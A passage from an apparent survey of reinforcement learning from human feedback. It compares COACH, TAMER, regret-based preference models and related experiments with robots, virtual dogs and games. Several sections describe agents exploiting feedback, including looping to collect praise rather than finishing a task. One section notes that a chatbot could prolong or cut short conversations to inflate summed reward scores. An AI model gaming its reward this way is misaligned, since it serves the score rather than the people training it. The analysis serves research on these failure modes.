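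MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH with a simulated trainer who sent the exact advantage at every step. The agent had to cross a grid of 40 cells, earning 5 points at the goal and losing 1 for each forbidden cell it entered. They ran COACH, TAMER and Q-learning 99 times each. COACH learned best. TAMER never reached the goal in 100 attempts in 29% of its runs, and Q-learning was still doing badly after 100 attempts in 14% of its runs. The comparison may be unfair to TAMER, because the version they describe added each signal to its estimate, whereas standard TAMER moves its estimate towards the signal.

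### Feedback in real time

A robot may choose 30 actions a second, and no trainer can judge them one by one. The practical version of the algorithm, Real-time COACH, therefore keeps a running record of recent actions called an eligibility trace. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It takes an action and adds up any button presses that have just arrived, so several quick presses make a stronger signal.
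2. It shrinks the trace by a factor λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, and adds the term ∇π/π for the action it took d steps ago.
3. It changes the policy in the direction of the trace, in proportion to the feedback.

In symbols, with e for the trace:

e ← λe + ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)

θ ← θ + α f e

The delay, d, allows for the trainer's reaction time. MacGlashan and colleagues set it to six steps of 33 milliseconds, or about 0.2 seconds, which is the shortest delay that TAMER allows for. The trace accounts for slower reactions by giving some credit to earlier actions. An action's weight is multiplied by λ with every further step, and the weights of all the actions add up to 1/(1 − λ). This sum can serve as a measure of how many steps the trace covers.

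| λ | Reach in steps | Reach at 33 ms a step | Weight of an action 1 second earlier | Weight of an action 1 minute earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | about 0.7 seconds | 21% | practically 0 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | about 330 seconds | 99.7% | 83% |

A trainer may want to comment on a single turn or on everything the robot has done in the last minute. Real-time COACH keeps several traces with different values of λ and lets her choose one each time she gives feedback. In the robot experiment, the +1 and −1 buttons selected the short trace, and a +4 button selected the long one.

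### Why COACH is not always myopic

We can also look at the trace from the point of view of a single action. The agent credits the action with the feedback that arrives for it, then with λ times the feedback for the next action, λ² times the feedback for the one after, and so on:

f₀ + λf₁ + λ²f₂ + …

This is the formula for the return, with λ in place of γ. At λ = 0, COACH uses only the next signal, as TAMER does, and at λ = 0.95 its horizon is less than a second. At λ = 0.9999, praise still reinforces an action taken minutes earlier, so the agent is far-sighted without planning. Baxter and colleagues studied an algorithm with the same update but with a single trace, no delay and a programmed reward. They call the trace's decay rate a "discount parameter".

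In the grid simulation, a longer trace made up for feedback that didn't account for future rewards. When the simulated trainer sent only the task's own rewards, and so gave no feedback on most steps, COACH performed poorly at λ = 0. At λ = 0.9 it learned reasonable behaviour, though more slowly than Q-learning.

A long eligibility trace doesn't help when the trainer's feedback is the exact advantage. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* shows that the advantages of later actions average zero while the agent follows its policy, because each advantage is measured against that policy's average. Crediting later feedback to an earlier action therefore only adds noise. A long trace helps when feedback differs from the advantage, for instance because the trainer waits to see the outcome before responding.

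Long traces have two drawbacks. In Baxter and colleagues' algorithm, the variance of the gradient estimate grows in proportion to 1/(1 − λ)², where λ is the decay rate, so raising λ from 0.95 to 0.9999 would multiply that factor by 250,000. And if a trainer used the long trace for all her feedback, the agent would add up future praise, which could lead it into positive circuits. Both are good reasons to keep the long trace for a button she presses rarely and deliberately.

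### Five behaviours for a TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues tried Real-time COACH on a TurtleBot, a small mobile robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot moved forward or backward, turned left or right, or did nothing. The algorithm received rough measurements of where two colours appeared in the camera image, the pink of a ball and the orange of a cylinder's top. The trainer, who was one of the researchers, could not see these measurements and gave feedback with a Nintendo Wii controller.

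| Behaviour | What the robot should do | Learned with COACH | Learned with TAMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push–pull | Approach the ball when it is far away and back off when it is near | yes | yes |
| Hide | Back away from the ball when it is near and turn away when it is far | yes | yes |
| Ball following | Go to the ball | yes | yes |
| Alternate | Go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder | yes | no |
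| Cylinder navigation | Go to the cylinder | yes | no |

With COACH, each behaviour took less than two minutes to train, including the time needed to check that it worked.

The trainer taught the last two behaviours in stages. For "alternate", the robot first learned to approach the ball and turn away once it was close, then learned to do the same with the cylinder. When both objects were present, it went back and forth between them. With TAMER, the robot forgot part of the ball behaviour while learning about the cylinder, and later drifted off course.

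For "cylinder navigation", the trainer used a method from animal training. After the robot learned to follow the ball, the trainer used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, then pressed the +4 button to reinforce the whole trip. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. The press also reinforced much of what the robot had done before the trip, because even after two minutes of continuous training, the long trace would have given its first action about 70% of the weight of its latest one.

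TAMER couldn't learn from this method because it credited each signal only to actions taken 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier. But it had learned to go to a ball, and going to a cylinder is no harder, so it would probably have learned this behaviour too if the trainer had rewarded each step directly. The failure shows that a long trace is useful, but it is little evidence for or against treating feedback as an advantage.

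The study is a demonstration by one expert, who knew how COACH worked and used the feedback strategies it was built for, diminishing returns and differential feedback. Poole and Lee also note that it remained unclear how COACH compared with other versions of TAMER, including one with its own actor and critic.

The robot also did not use the exact algorithm in the proof. MacGlashan and colleagues changed the action preferences directly instead of following the policy gradient, to make the robot respond faster. Under this rule, feedback of −1 can weaken even a strong preference for an action. However, constant praise no longer cancels out, because it strengthens whatever the robot does most often.

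### How a reward taught TAMER to stop staying

The two algorithms differed most clearly in a test that MacGlashan and colleagues designed to show TAMER forgetting. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it saw the ball and move forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer taught it to stay by rapidly pressing the reward button many times, then taught it to move forward when the cylinder was alone. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed, but after the trainer rewarded it with a single press, it drove forward.

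For example, suppose that with both objects in view, TAMER predicts feedback of 4 for staying and 3 for moving forward (the numbers are invented). The trainer sends +1 for staying. TAMER treats this as a measurement of how good staying is, and it is well below the 4 it predicted. If the update closes half the gap, the prediction for staying drops to 2.5, which is below the prediction for moving forward. COACH, which has no prediction to correct, makes the last action more likely after any positive feedback, so the same +1 makes staying more likely.

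The right algorithm depends on what the trainer means. If she is giving brief approval for something the robot has already learned, COACH interprets it correctly. If she is grading actions out of five, a 1 means the action was poor, and TAMER is right to lower its estimate. The shrinking rewards given to Ho and colleagues' virtual dog support COACH's interpretation.

### Deep COACH in Minecraft

The TurtleBot relied on image measurements that the researchers had designed by hand. In 2019, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* introduced Deep COACH, which uses a neural network to learn from raw screen images. The agent had to navigate a 10-by-10-cell room in the video game *Minecraft* by moving forward, turning left or turning right. Two of the researchers trained it, with the game slowed to a fifth of its normal speed to give them time to react.

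As in Deep TAMER, a pre-trained part of the network compressed the images, so the researchers had to train only two small layers from feedback. They made two other important changes.

The agent stored each signal with up to ten of the steps leading to it, and learned repeatedly from random samples of these sequences. It used a short trace (λ = 0.35), so an action three steps before the last had about 4% of the last one's weight. Reusing old signals fits poorly with COACH's assumption that feedback depends on the agent's current policy. In the three-action example, a stored +1 for the middle action would keep encouraging it after the agent had moved on to the best one. Deep COACH corrects for changes in how likely the agent is to choose an action, but it can't change a stored signal to match how the trainer would judge that action now.

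The other change was a strong bonus for keeping the action probabilities close to equal, which helped with the slow response to feedback once one action had become very probable. The original COACH, running on the same compressed images, sometimes settled on a single repeated action that no amount of feedback could change. With the bonus, a few signals were enough to change Deep COACH's most probable action. The agent always took that action, because a trainer cannot easily judge behaviour that keeps changing at random. This also departed from the theory, which assumes that the agent samples its actions.

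In the first task, the agent had to reach a gold block in the middle of the room. After a few attempts, both Deep COACH and Deep TAMER reached it consistently over five trials, but the original COACH did not. In the second task, the agent had to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room. Deep COACH learned to do this within 500 steps, while Deep TAMER kept stopping and sometimes alternated between turning left and turning right. Deep COACH occasionally cut across the room, but usually recovered within a few updates. Each trial ran for 10 to 15 minutes, and the Deep COACH agents needed fewer than 100 signals to learn each behaviour.

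Feedback to Deep COACH was mostly negative at first and almost stopped once the agent behaved correctly. The researchers take this as a sign that the feedback depended on the policy. But they gave the feedback themselves, knowing that their algorithm did not need praise for behaviour it had already learned. They left tests with ordinary users to future work.

Not all later systems treat feedback as an advantage. *GUIDE* (2024) collects a continuous rating at every decision and combines it with the task's occasional rewards. It also trains a second network to predict the ratings, so that it can eventually replace the person. *Pref-GUIDE* uses ratings from 50 people who trained agents this way, and reports that the same person often rated similar behaviour very differently, especially in the two longer and more exploratory games. The paper attributes this inconsistency to trainers raising their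 standards during training, as policy-dependent feedback would predict, though inattention could also cause it.

### A different method with the same name

A different method is also called COACH, short for "COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans". *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues, 2019) extends D-COACH, a neural-network version of it. The method is for actions that vary continuously, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. When the agent makes a mistake, the trainer signals which way to correct the action, with +1 for more and −1 for less. If the agent steered at 0.2 and the correction size is 0.1, a +1 makes 0.3 the new target for that situation. The trainer can therefore give +1 after a bad action, whereas in the COACH of MacGlashan and colleagues a +1 would make that action more likely.

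## Is human feedback a reward, a value, an advantage or a message?

A +1 from a trainer can mean several things, and an algorithm that assumes the wrong one may learn bad behaviour from sensible feedback. One solution is to build a learner that copes with several meanings. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* proposes one, called E-COACH (Episodic COACH), and compares it with the original COACH, TAMER and Q-learning. It considers three kinds of trainer:

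- A reward trainer sends the immediate reward of each step.
- A policy trainer has a target policy in mind and sends 1 if the action matches it and 0 if not.
- An advantage trainer sends the action's advantage under the agent's current policy.

| Algorithm | Immediate reward | Policy label | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-COACH | converges | converges | converges |
| Original COACH | converges, perhaps to a poor policy | converges, perhaps to a poor policy | should converge |
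| TAMER | fails | works if the agent explores enough | uncertain |
| Q-learning | converges to the best policy | converges to the target policy | no proof, but did well in simulation |

TAMER fails with the reward trainer for the same reason as the myopic learner in the corridor. With the advantage trainer, the correct signal for an action changes as the agent improves. TAMER had trouble with this in the paper's simulation, although the paper mentions an earlier test in which it did well.

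The original COACH can go wrong because its update leaves out the task's discount factor. Suppose going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 and then nothing. At γ = 0.5, left is worth 4 + 5 = 9 and right is worth 10, so right is better. A COACH agent whose trace never fades (λ = 1) values left at 4 + 10 = 14 and goes left. Setting λ to 0.5 would fix this example, but COACH would still weight late steps in an attempt as much as early ones, whereas the policy-gradient theorem gives later steps less weight. E-COACH multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the attempt began. The E-COACH paper's abstract lists advantage feedback among the cases where COACH can do badly, but its analysis reaches the same conclusion as MacGlashan and colleagues, that COACH should converge under advantage feedback.

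The results for policy labels depend on the agent being able to keep earning 1s after it reaches the goal, because the proof assumes that the target policy earns them forever. The corridor task ends at the goal, so the target policy earns only three 1s, which are worth 2.71 at γ = 0.9. Moving back and forth between cells 1 and 2 earns a 1 every other step forever, which is worth 5.26. E-COACH and Q-learning are both designed to maximise this discounted sum, so policy labels could lead either of them into a positive circuit. This did not happen in the paper's simulation, where both algorithms did well with all three trainers.

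### Labels as evidence

An agent can avoid this trap by treating a label as evidence about what the trainer wants, so that there is nothing to add up. Policy Shaping, which Shane Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013, works this way. It assumes that the trainer labels actions correctly with some probability C. If an action has received d more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is the right action is

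C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

With C = 0.8, one "right" label gives an 80% probability that the action is correct, and two give 94%. If the trainer then labels the action "wrong" once, the probability returns to 80%. Further praise makes the agent more certain that the action is correct, but it does not increase the reward for repeating it. If the task also has a programmed reward, the agent multiplies these probabilities by the ones it has learned from that reward.

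In Policy Shaping, a trainer's silence doesn't change the agent's estimate of whether an action was right. Robert Loftin and colleagues designed SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning) to learn from silence too, by modelling how often a trainer says nothing after right actions and after wrong ones. If a trainer stays silent after 70% of right actions but only 10% of wrong ones, silence raises a 50% probability that an action was right to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5%. If another trainer praises right actions and ignores mistakes, silence suggests that the action was wrong. An agent that knew Cobot's User M had stopped rewarding familiar actions they liked could have taken the silence as approval.

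### Incentives or comments?

Experiments can test whether people mean their feedback as rewards to collect or as comments to interpret. Ho and colleagues used the garden task described earlier, in which a virtual dog must follow a path to a house on a nine-tile grid, with a garden covering four of the tiles. In the first experiment, 39 people each judged one step by each of 24 different dogs. Together the steps covered every possible move, so the researchers could work out what a reward-maximising dog would learn from each person's feedback. Because no dog had a history, the feedback could not depend on earlier behaviour.

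Of the 39 people, 36 gave feedback that would reward a dog for going round in a loop. One six-step loop, up the path and back through the garden, earned an average total of 1.20, with each signal ranging from −1 to 1. When Ho and colleagues asked, 35 of the 39 said a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing at all, so most did not think the scoldings would outweigh the praise.

The type of reward made little difference. In a follow-up, 40 people could use shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, and another 40 could use only words. The feedback contained loops for 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second. People seem to use a biscuit, an obvious incentive, much as they use "good dog".

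These trainers never saw a dog exploit a loop, so they may have overlooked this possibility. Ho and colleagues therefore had 180 people train live learners for ten "days" of up to ten steps each. Four of the six kinds of learner tried to maximise total reward, and the other two treated each signal as evidence about the target policy, much as SABL does. Simulations had shown that a trainer could teach all six by rewarding only arrival at the house and punishing mistakes.

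People successfully taught the two learners that treated feedback as evidence. The four reward-maximisers learned to stay on the path, but they tended to collect praise there instead of going into the house. Their trainers did not reduce praise for steps along the way any more than other trainers did (p = 0.86). They even gave slightly more of it to learners that planned ahead, which were the hardest to teach. Reward-maximisers were again harder to teach in two more experiments with 180 people each, one in which the dogs never explored at random and one in which the learners appeared as children.

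This is good evidence that people don't design their feedback to be added up, but it doesn't show that they are sending messages in any richer sense. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* points out that the two kinds of learner behave alike if the reward-maximiser gives little weight to the future. A TAMER agent would therefore probably have learned the task too, since most people praised the right steps. The trainers may also have wanted to provide incentives but lacked the skill. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, explain that this is hard because each reward along the way can make some other action attractive, which the trainer must then notice and punish. But if people had meant their praise as an incentive, they would probably have praised the dog at least somewhat less once they saw it collecting praise and ignoring the house.

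*Social is special* also considers what a learner could gain by treating feedback as a message. In one example, a mother scolds her toddler for starting to climb onto a chair, because he could go on to reach the kitchen counter and a knife. If he learns only that climbing the chair brings scolding, he may look for another way up, but if he takes the scolding as a message about value, he can infer that something further along is bad. The mother's feedback is forward-looking in the strict sense, since she judges the climb by what it could lead to.

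The message here is about an action's long-term value, whereas the learners in the dog experiments inferred only whether the action was right or wrong. There is less direct evidence that people interpret feedback in this richer way. Most of the studies that Ho and colleagues cite for the necessary mental abilities concern children who watch and imitate adults, not people who receive rewards and punishments. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) provides more direct evidence. In that study, people expected a harmless punishment that communicates disapproval to work as well as a harmful one, which would make little sense if punishment were only an incentive.

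*Social is special* (2017) does not treat the absence of feedback as a signal, so a child whose father has stopped praising her for sharing has no reason to value sharing less. In SABL, silence can be a strong signal. Both can be right, because a trainer who watches each step and says nothing may be withholding feedback, but a father who has left the room is not.

### Choosing between two clips

Developers of language models more often ask people which of two pieces of behaviour is better than how good one of them is. To learn from such choices, an algorithm needs a formula for how likely a person is to choose each option. Suppose someone watches two short clips of an agent. The usual formula assumes that she compares the total reward collected in each:

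P(prefers clip 1) = logistic(reward in clip 1 − reward in clip 2)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50% and a large positive difference into one close to 100%.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret instead, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible. With a star for values under an optimal policy, and sums over the steps in a clip,

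regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)] = −Σ A*(s, a)

P(prefers clip 1) = logistic(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1)

If actions have predictable results and there is no discounting, the values of the states in the middle of the clip cancel out:

regret = V*(start) − [reward in the clip + V*(end)]

Someone who follows this formula therefore considers both what the agent earned during the clip and what it could still achieve from where the clip ends.

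Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual formula predicts a 50% chance of choosing either. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4, because the agent wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. The regret formula predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time. Knox and colleagues also describe a car speeding towards a wall that it has not yet hit, and another that has just escaped a crash with a scrape. Only the second car has been penalised so far, but most people would presumably say it was driven better.

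To test the formulas, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a grid of 100 cells. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost a small amount that depended on the road. Participants practised, drove the van twice on the test map, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

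Regret predicted these choices better, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. In other words, the regret formula typically gave a probability of about 57% to the choice a person made, compared with 54% for the usual total-reward formula and 50% for a coin toss, so much of what people did remains unexplained.

In an analysis that bears more directly on foresight, Knox and colleagues looked at pairs of clips with the same difference in total reward. People tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more (a correlation of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001). They would not have shown this preference if they had considered only the reward collected in each clip.

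This evidence is stronger than the success of myopic agents, because people could not have made these choices by counting only the rewards in front of them. The game was also designed to make the best route hard to work out from most cells. However, participants could see the destination, and a preference for ending up closer to it would produce much the same pattern. They may have judged progress by eye instead of estimating what the van would earn.

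The formula also affects how much an algorithm can learn from people's choices. The usual formula predicts the same choices between clips of equal length whether each step gives a reward of 1 or −1, but with a reward of 1 the agent would do best by never reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues prove that regret-based choices, given enough of them, always identify a reward function with the right optimal policies, and that choices based on total reward may not. Both formulas led to near-optimal driving with enough human data, but the regret formula did so more often with less data. The researchers had collected extra comparisons to help the usual formula, because it produced policies worse than random driving without them.

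### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people choose by regret but an algorithm assumes they choose by total reward, the algorithm learns approximate advantages and treats them as rewards. Knox and colleagues examined this mistake in the paper that reported the 1,080 simulations discussed earlier. Exact advantages, whose highest value in every state is 0, do no harm as rewards. But adding a constant to them can keep an agent from finishing its task, as in the corridor. People's choices between equally long clips cannot rule out such a constant, because it does not change the predicted choices.

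One remedy is to include clips that continue past the end of the task, with a reward of 0 for each step after it. In 30 small grid worlds, this moved the best score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way to 0. In another test, on 90 grid worlds, Knox and colleagues subtracted the best score in each state from every score in that state. It then made no difference whether the agent added up the scores or took the action with the highest score.

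Taking the action with the highest score, as TAMER does, is simpler. Adding up advantages mostly wastes effort because they already contain the information the agent needs. But the mistake also helped Q-learning, which needed less experience when it used the learned advantages as rewards instead of the game's true rewards, because it did not have to wait for a distant outcome. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the usual formula has worked so well despite describing people poorly.

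They apply the same argument to chatbots. In the training method behind ChatGPT, people compare replies to the same prompt, a model learns from these comparisons to score replies, and the chatbot learns to produce replies with high scores. Each reply counts as a complete task, even in the middle of a conversation. The chatbot generates a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but the score is for the whole reply. Later turns play no part in the training, so in effect γ = 0.

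If the score is a reward, this choice needs a justification, because rewards in a conversation should add up over its turns. Knox and colleagues found no justification in the work they reviewed. The choice makes sense, with no change to the code, if the score is an advantage, because the best reply has the highest advantage whatever the discount factor.

The success of chatbots does not show that the people who compare their replies are looking ahead. Two replies to the same prompt start from the same state, so the state's value cancels out, and raters who think in action values or in advantages would make the same choice. A rater who considers only the present reply might also agree with them on most pairs. The distinction matters if a developer adds up the scores over a whole conversation. If the scores are advantages with an arbitrary constant added, a chatbot could raise its total by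 prolonging the conversation when the constant is positive, or by cutting it short when the constant is negative.

### Can people learn to answer in a particular way?

Since no formula fits people closely, another option is to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. In one experiment, they showed one group the total reward of each clip, another group its regret, and a control group neither. They did not ask anyone to use the numbers. Each group had about 40 people after data filtering, and showing either number moved people's choices towards the formula based on it (p < 0.01).

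A real trainer won't have these numbers, because calculating them requires the reward function that the algorithm is trying to learn. The second experiment therefore taught people to work out one of the quantities. With ten people per group and 50 comparisons each, training again changed their choices in the intended direction (p < 0.01). Algorithms learned good reward functions more often from people trained to use regret than from untrained people. Choices from people trained to use total reward gave comparatively poor results, even though these people followed their formula more closely than untrained people did.

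The effect of regret training did not carry over to a new game with a spaceship and different rewards. People who had learned to compare total rewards still did so there, but those trained on regret followed the regret formula no more closely than untrained people. The regret-trained group also reported more trouble concentrating, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning regret and then a new game was tiring. This suggests that deliberate forecasting takes effort, at least for people new to the task. Changing only the wording of the question also moved answers in the intended direction, but the effect was significant only for some formulas and settings.

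The same paper distinguishes two kinds of foresight, which the 2022 experiment could not separate because its game had no randomness. Suppose a van enters a tunnel that sends it to a random exit. One exit is fatal, but the van comes out next to its destination. A trainer judging the decision to enter may call it reckless, while a trainer judging the van's new position will be pleased. Both are thinking about the future, but only the second gives the van credit for luck.

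Other recent work mostly builds on the regret result rather than testing it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses simulated people who choose by the change in expected return, which includes the effect of luck, and cites the 2022 study as its reason for not using total reward. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a formula between total reward and regret. It assumes that people understand where the behaviour they are watching leads, but not what the best possible behaviour would achieve. This requires less knowledge than regret does, and people might gain that knowledge just by watching the agent for a while.

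### Which readings require foresight?

A trainer normally has to predict what will follow an action to judge its value, advantage or regret. She does not need to do so to give an immediate reward, or to label a move "right" or "wrong" when she already knows the right one. People's preference for clips that improved the van's prospects is the best evidence in this section that they look ahead. The dog experiments are weaker evidence because the instructions had already told people which route was correct.

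The first dog experiment contains evidence against foresight. When Ho and colleagues grouped people by their patterns of feedback, 15 of the 39 mostly rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 judged the tile the dog stepped onto, so they praised it for staying on the path even when it walked away from the house. Eleven of these 16 had mentioned the house when describing the goal, so most had understood the task. Ho and colleagues suggest that this group may have been teaching "stay on the path" first and leaving the rest for later. That would be sensible, but their feedback on a single step would still be a poor guide to whether it brought the dog closer to the house.

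One trainer can probably mix these kinds of feedback. Trainers praised the virtual dogs in the earlier sections both for being correct and for improving, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues shifted people's choices just by showing them a number. The proofs for E-COACH assume that a trainer gives one kind of feedback throughout, so they do not cover a mixture.

A myopic learner can tolerate some mixtures of feedback types. If a trainer labels correct moves and also gives the same praise for every step on the path, the correct moves still rank highest. Adding the advantages of an optimal policy is also harmless, because they favour the same moves. A change in the trainer's standards during training is more dangerous. Suppose she once gave a mediocre move 0.5 because it was an improvement, and now gives the best move only 0.2 because it has become routine. A TAMER agent that has learned both numbers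 will go back to the mediocre move.

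## How well can an agent perform when human feedback is its only guide?

Feedback that ranks the moves in the right order can teach a myopic agent a task within minutes. In the early TAMER experiments, though, the agents' final performance was much less impressive than their learning speed.

### A fast start in Tetris

Knox and Stone had nine people train Tetris agents on a board 10 cells wide and 20 high. Five of the trainers knew artificial intelligence well, and four had no background in computer science. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 rows. Knox and Stone compared them with published agents that had learned from the game's own score.

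| Method | Rows cleared in game 3 | Rows cleared at its best | Games needed to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy search with reinforcement learning | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

After three games the TAMER agents were far ahead, but the best of the other methods eventually cleared nearly 9,000 times as many rows.

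The early lead is partly due to the last three methods in the table playing at least 100 games before they change anything, so they could not have improved by the third. One version of the relational learner cleared about 42 rows in its third game, but its designers rejected it because it had lost its skill by the fifth. The count of three games also leaves out the two practice runs each trainer had first, as Knox and Stone explain in their 2009 paper.

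The gap in final scores is too large for such details to matter. A row has 10 cells and a piece fills 4, so clearing a row takes two and a half pieces. An agent that clears 66 rows survives for roughly 200 pieces, and one that clears 586,103 survives for about 1.5 million. At one piece every two seconds, the longer game would last more than a month. A trainer can easily see that a hole in the stack is bad, but she would struggle to tell which of two tidy placements makes the agent more likely to lose the game a hundred thousand pieces later.

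### A closer race in Mountain Car

Knox and Stone compared TAMER with Sarsa in Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Sarsa is similar to Q-learning, but it updates each estimate using the action the agent takes next, not the best one available. They tuned one Sarsa agent to do well over its first three attempts and another over its first 20.

Over 20 attempts, the 19 trainers' agents consistently reached the top faster than the first Sarsa agent. They also beat the second Sarsa agent for the first five attempts, then performed about as well as it did. Agents with the five best trainers stayed ahead of both Sarsa agents, while those with the five worst fell somewhat behind the second. The four trainers with no background in computer science did at least as well as the other 15.

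The performance gap between agents with and without a trainer is probably smaller here because good driving is easy to recognise. Pushing in whichever direction the car is already rolling works well nearly everywhere, and a trainer can see whether the agent is doing it. Even so, Knox and Stone concluded that well-tuned learners without a trainer eventually perform better if they have many more attempts.

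### What holds a trained agent back?

A TAMER agent is trained only to get approval, so it has no incentive to improve once its trainer is satisfied. Knox and colleagues noticed that trainers usually accept any policy that seems good enough rather than holding out for one ideal policy, and that they may accept more policies as they get bored. Most Tetris trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the agent any better, whereas an agent learning from the score would have kept learning.

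Trainers also make mistakes. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, call human feedback "informationally rich yet flawed" and a programmed reward "poor yet flawless". The reward gives little information at any one moment, but by definition it is never wrong about the task. The effect of a trainer's mistakes depends on whether they are random or consistent. If she picks the better of two moves 80% of the time and her errors are independent, an agent that follows the majority of five judgements of the same pair will be right 94% of the time. But if she always prefers the worse move, more feedback increases the agent's confidence in that move.

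Changing standards, like those behind the inconsistent ratings in *Pref-GUIDE*, fall somewhere in between, and they may hurt performance less than one would expect. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people often gave different ratings to stretches of behaviour that had earned similar rewards. Yet agents trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings calculated from the reward.

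The effect of fatigue is harder to measure. In Tetris, trainers gave more feedback per game until the third game and then much less, although the games stayed about as long. They may have been tired or may have given up on further improvement. The effect on the agent is the same in either case, because TAMER does not learn when trainers give no feedback.

The feedback model can also limit performance, but the Tetris model was capable of far better play. It was a weighted sum of 22 board features, and the cross-entropy method in the table also used a weighted sum of such features. A TAMER agent with that method's weights would have made the same moves. TAMER scores a placement by how much it changes the features, but all the options start from the same board, so it would still rank them in the same order.

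So good weights existed, but training with human feedback didn't find them. Knox and Stone suspected that the cause was TAMER's practice of updating the weights after each feedback signal with a fixed step size. Similar procedures had repeatedly failed in Tetris when trained on the game's own reward, and Knox and Stone's own Sarsa agent cleared only about 30 rows after hundreds of games. They also suggested that a weighted sum might be able to represent an excellent policy but not the trainer's feedback. TAMER fits its weights to that feedback, and the best fit may not give the best ranking of placements.

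Finally, a trainer can't approve of a strategy she doesn't recognise as good. In Mountain Car, someone who didn't know the rocking trick would train the agent out of it. If the agent were learning from the task's reward, the faster climb would eventually improve its score, but TAMER has no such check on the trainer's judgment. MONA trains AI systems on an overseer's approval of each step, and its designers expect these systems to perform somewhat worse for much the same reason.

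### Why the trainer's own skill is not the limit

An agent that copies demonstrations usually plays no better than the person demonstrating. An agent trained with feedback can outplay its trainer, because the trainer only needs to recognise a good move, not make it. Warnell and colleagues tested this with Deep TAMER in the Atari game *Bowling*, where the maximum score is 270. Several deep reinforcement learning methods of the time had scored only 35 to 70, even after days of training.

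Nine people each played two games, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes, and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. A session typically produced around 1,000 feedback signals. On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's after 15. Six of the nine agents ended up playing better than their trainers, and the other three at least matched them.

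Two standard deep reinforcement learning programs and the original TAMER, which uses a linear model, learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes. Deep TAMER also beat the best previous *Bowling* agent, which had learned from both human demonstrations and the game's reward. Warnell and colleagues take this as a sign that feedback is the better choice when a task is hard to do but easy to judge.

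*Bowling* fits that description well. A player has to position the bowler, release the ball and then make it spin at the right moment, while a judge only has to see how many pins fall. Every throw also starts from much the same situation, so an agent that finds one good throw can repeat it. The trainers were beginners who had played two games, so the comparison with the professional tester is the more impressive one.

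The experiment provides less evidence about whether the task needed a trainer. *GUIDE* used a modified version of *Bowling* in which the agent makes all its choices for a throw at once and then receives a reward for the pins it knocks down. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent without human feedback did almost as well in that version as agents with a trainer.

A trainer's abilities still affect how well the agent performs, even if the agent can outscore her. Before training began, the 50 people in the *GUIDE* study took six short tests, such as rotating shapes in their heads and reacting to a colour change. People with higher scores tended to train better agents, and the two tests of handling shapes mentally were the best predictors. The strength of the link is unclear because the paper reports a correlation of 7.522, and a correlation can't exceed 1.

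### Adding the task's own reward

If feedback gives a fast start and the task's reward leads to better final performance, an agent could use both. Knox and colleagues had warned in 2009 against simply adding the two. A year later, Knox and Stone tested eight ways of combining them in Mountain Car. They took the finished models of feedback from two of the 19 trainers, one typical and one the best, and used each to help a Sarsa agent that received a reward of −1 for every step until it reached the top. Each agent made 500 attempts.

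| How the agent uses the predicted feedback | Does its influence fade? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adds it to the action values, but only when choosing an action (action biasing) | yes | best overall |
| Lets the TAMER agent choose some of the actions (control sharing) | yes | second best |
| Adds it to the task's reward (reward shaping) | yes | better than Sarsa alone |
| Adds it to the action values when choosing and when learning (Q augmentation) | no | better than Sarsa alone |
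| Uses it as the starting point for the action values | no | little gain |
| Adds a reward for moving to states where the best action has higher predicted feedback | no | almost no effect |
| Treats the TAMER agent's choice as an extra action | no | helped with the best trainer, hurt with the typical one |
| Treats it as one more input to the action values | no | worse than Sarsa alone |

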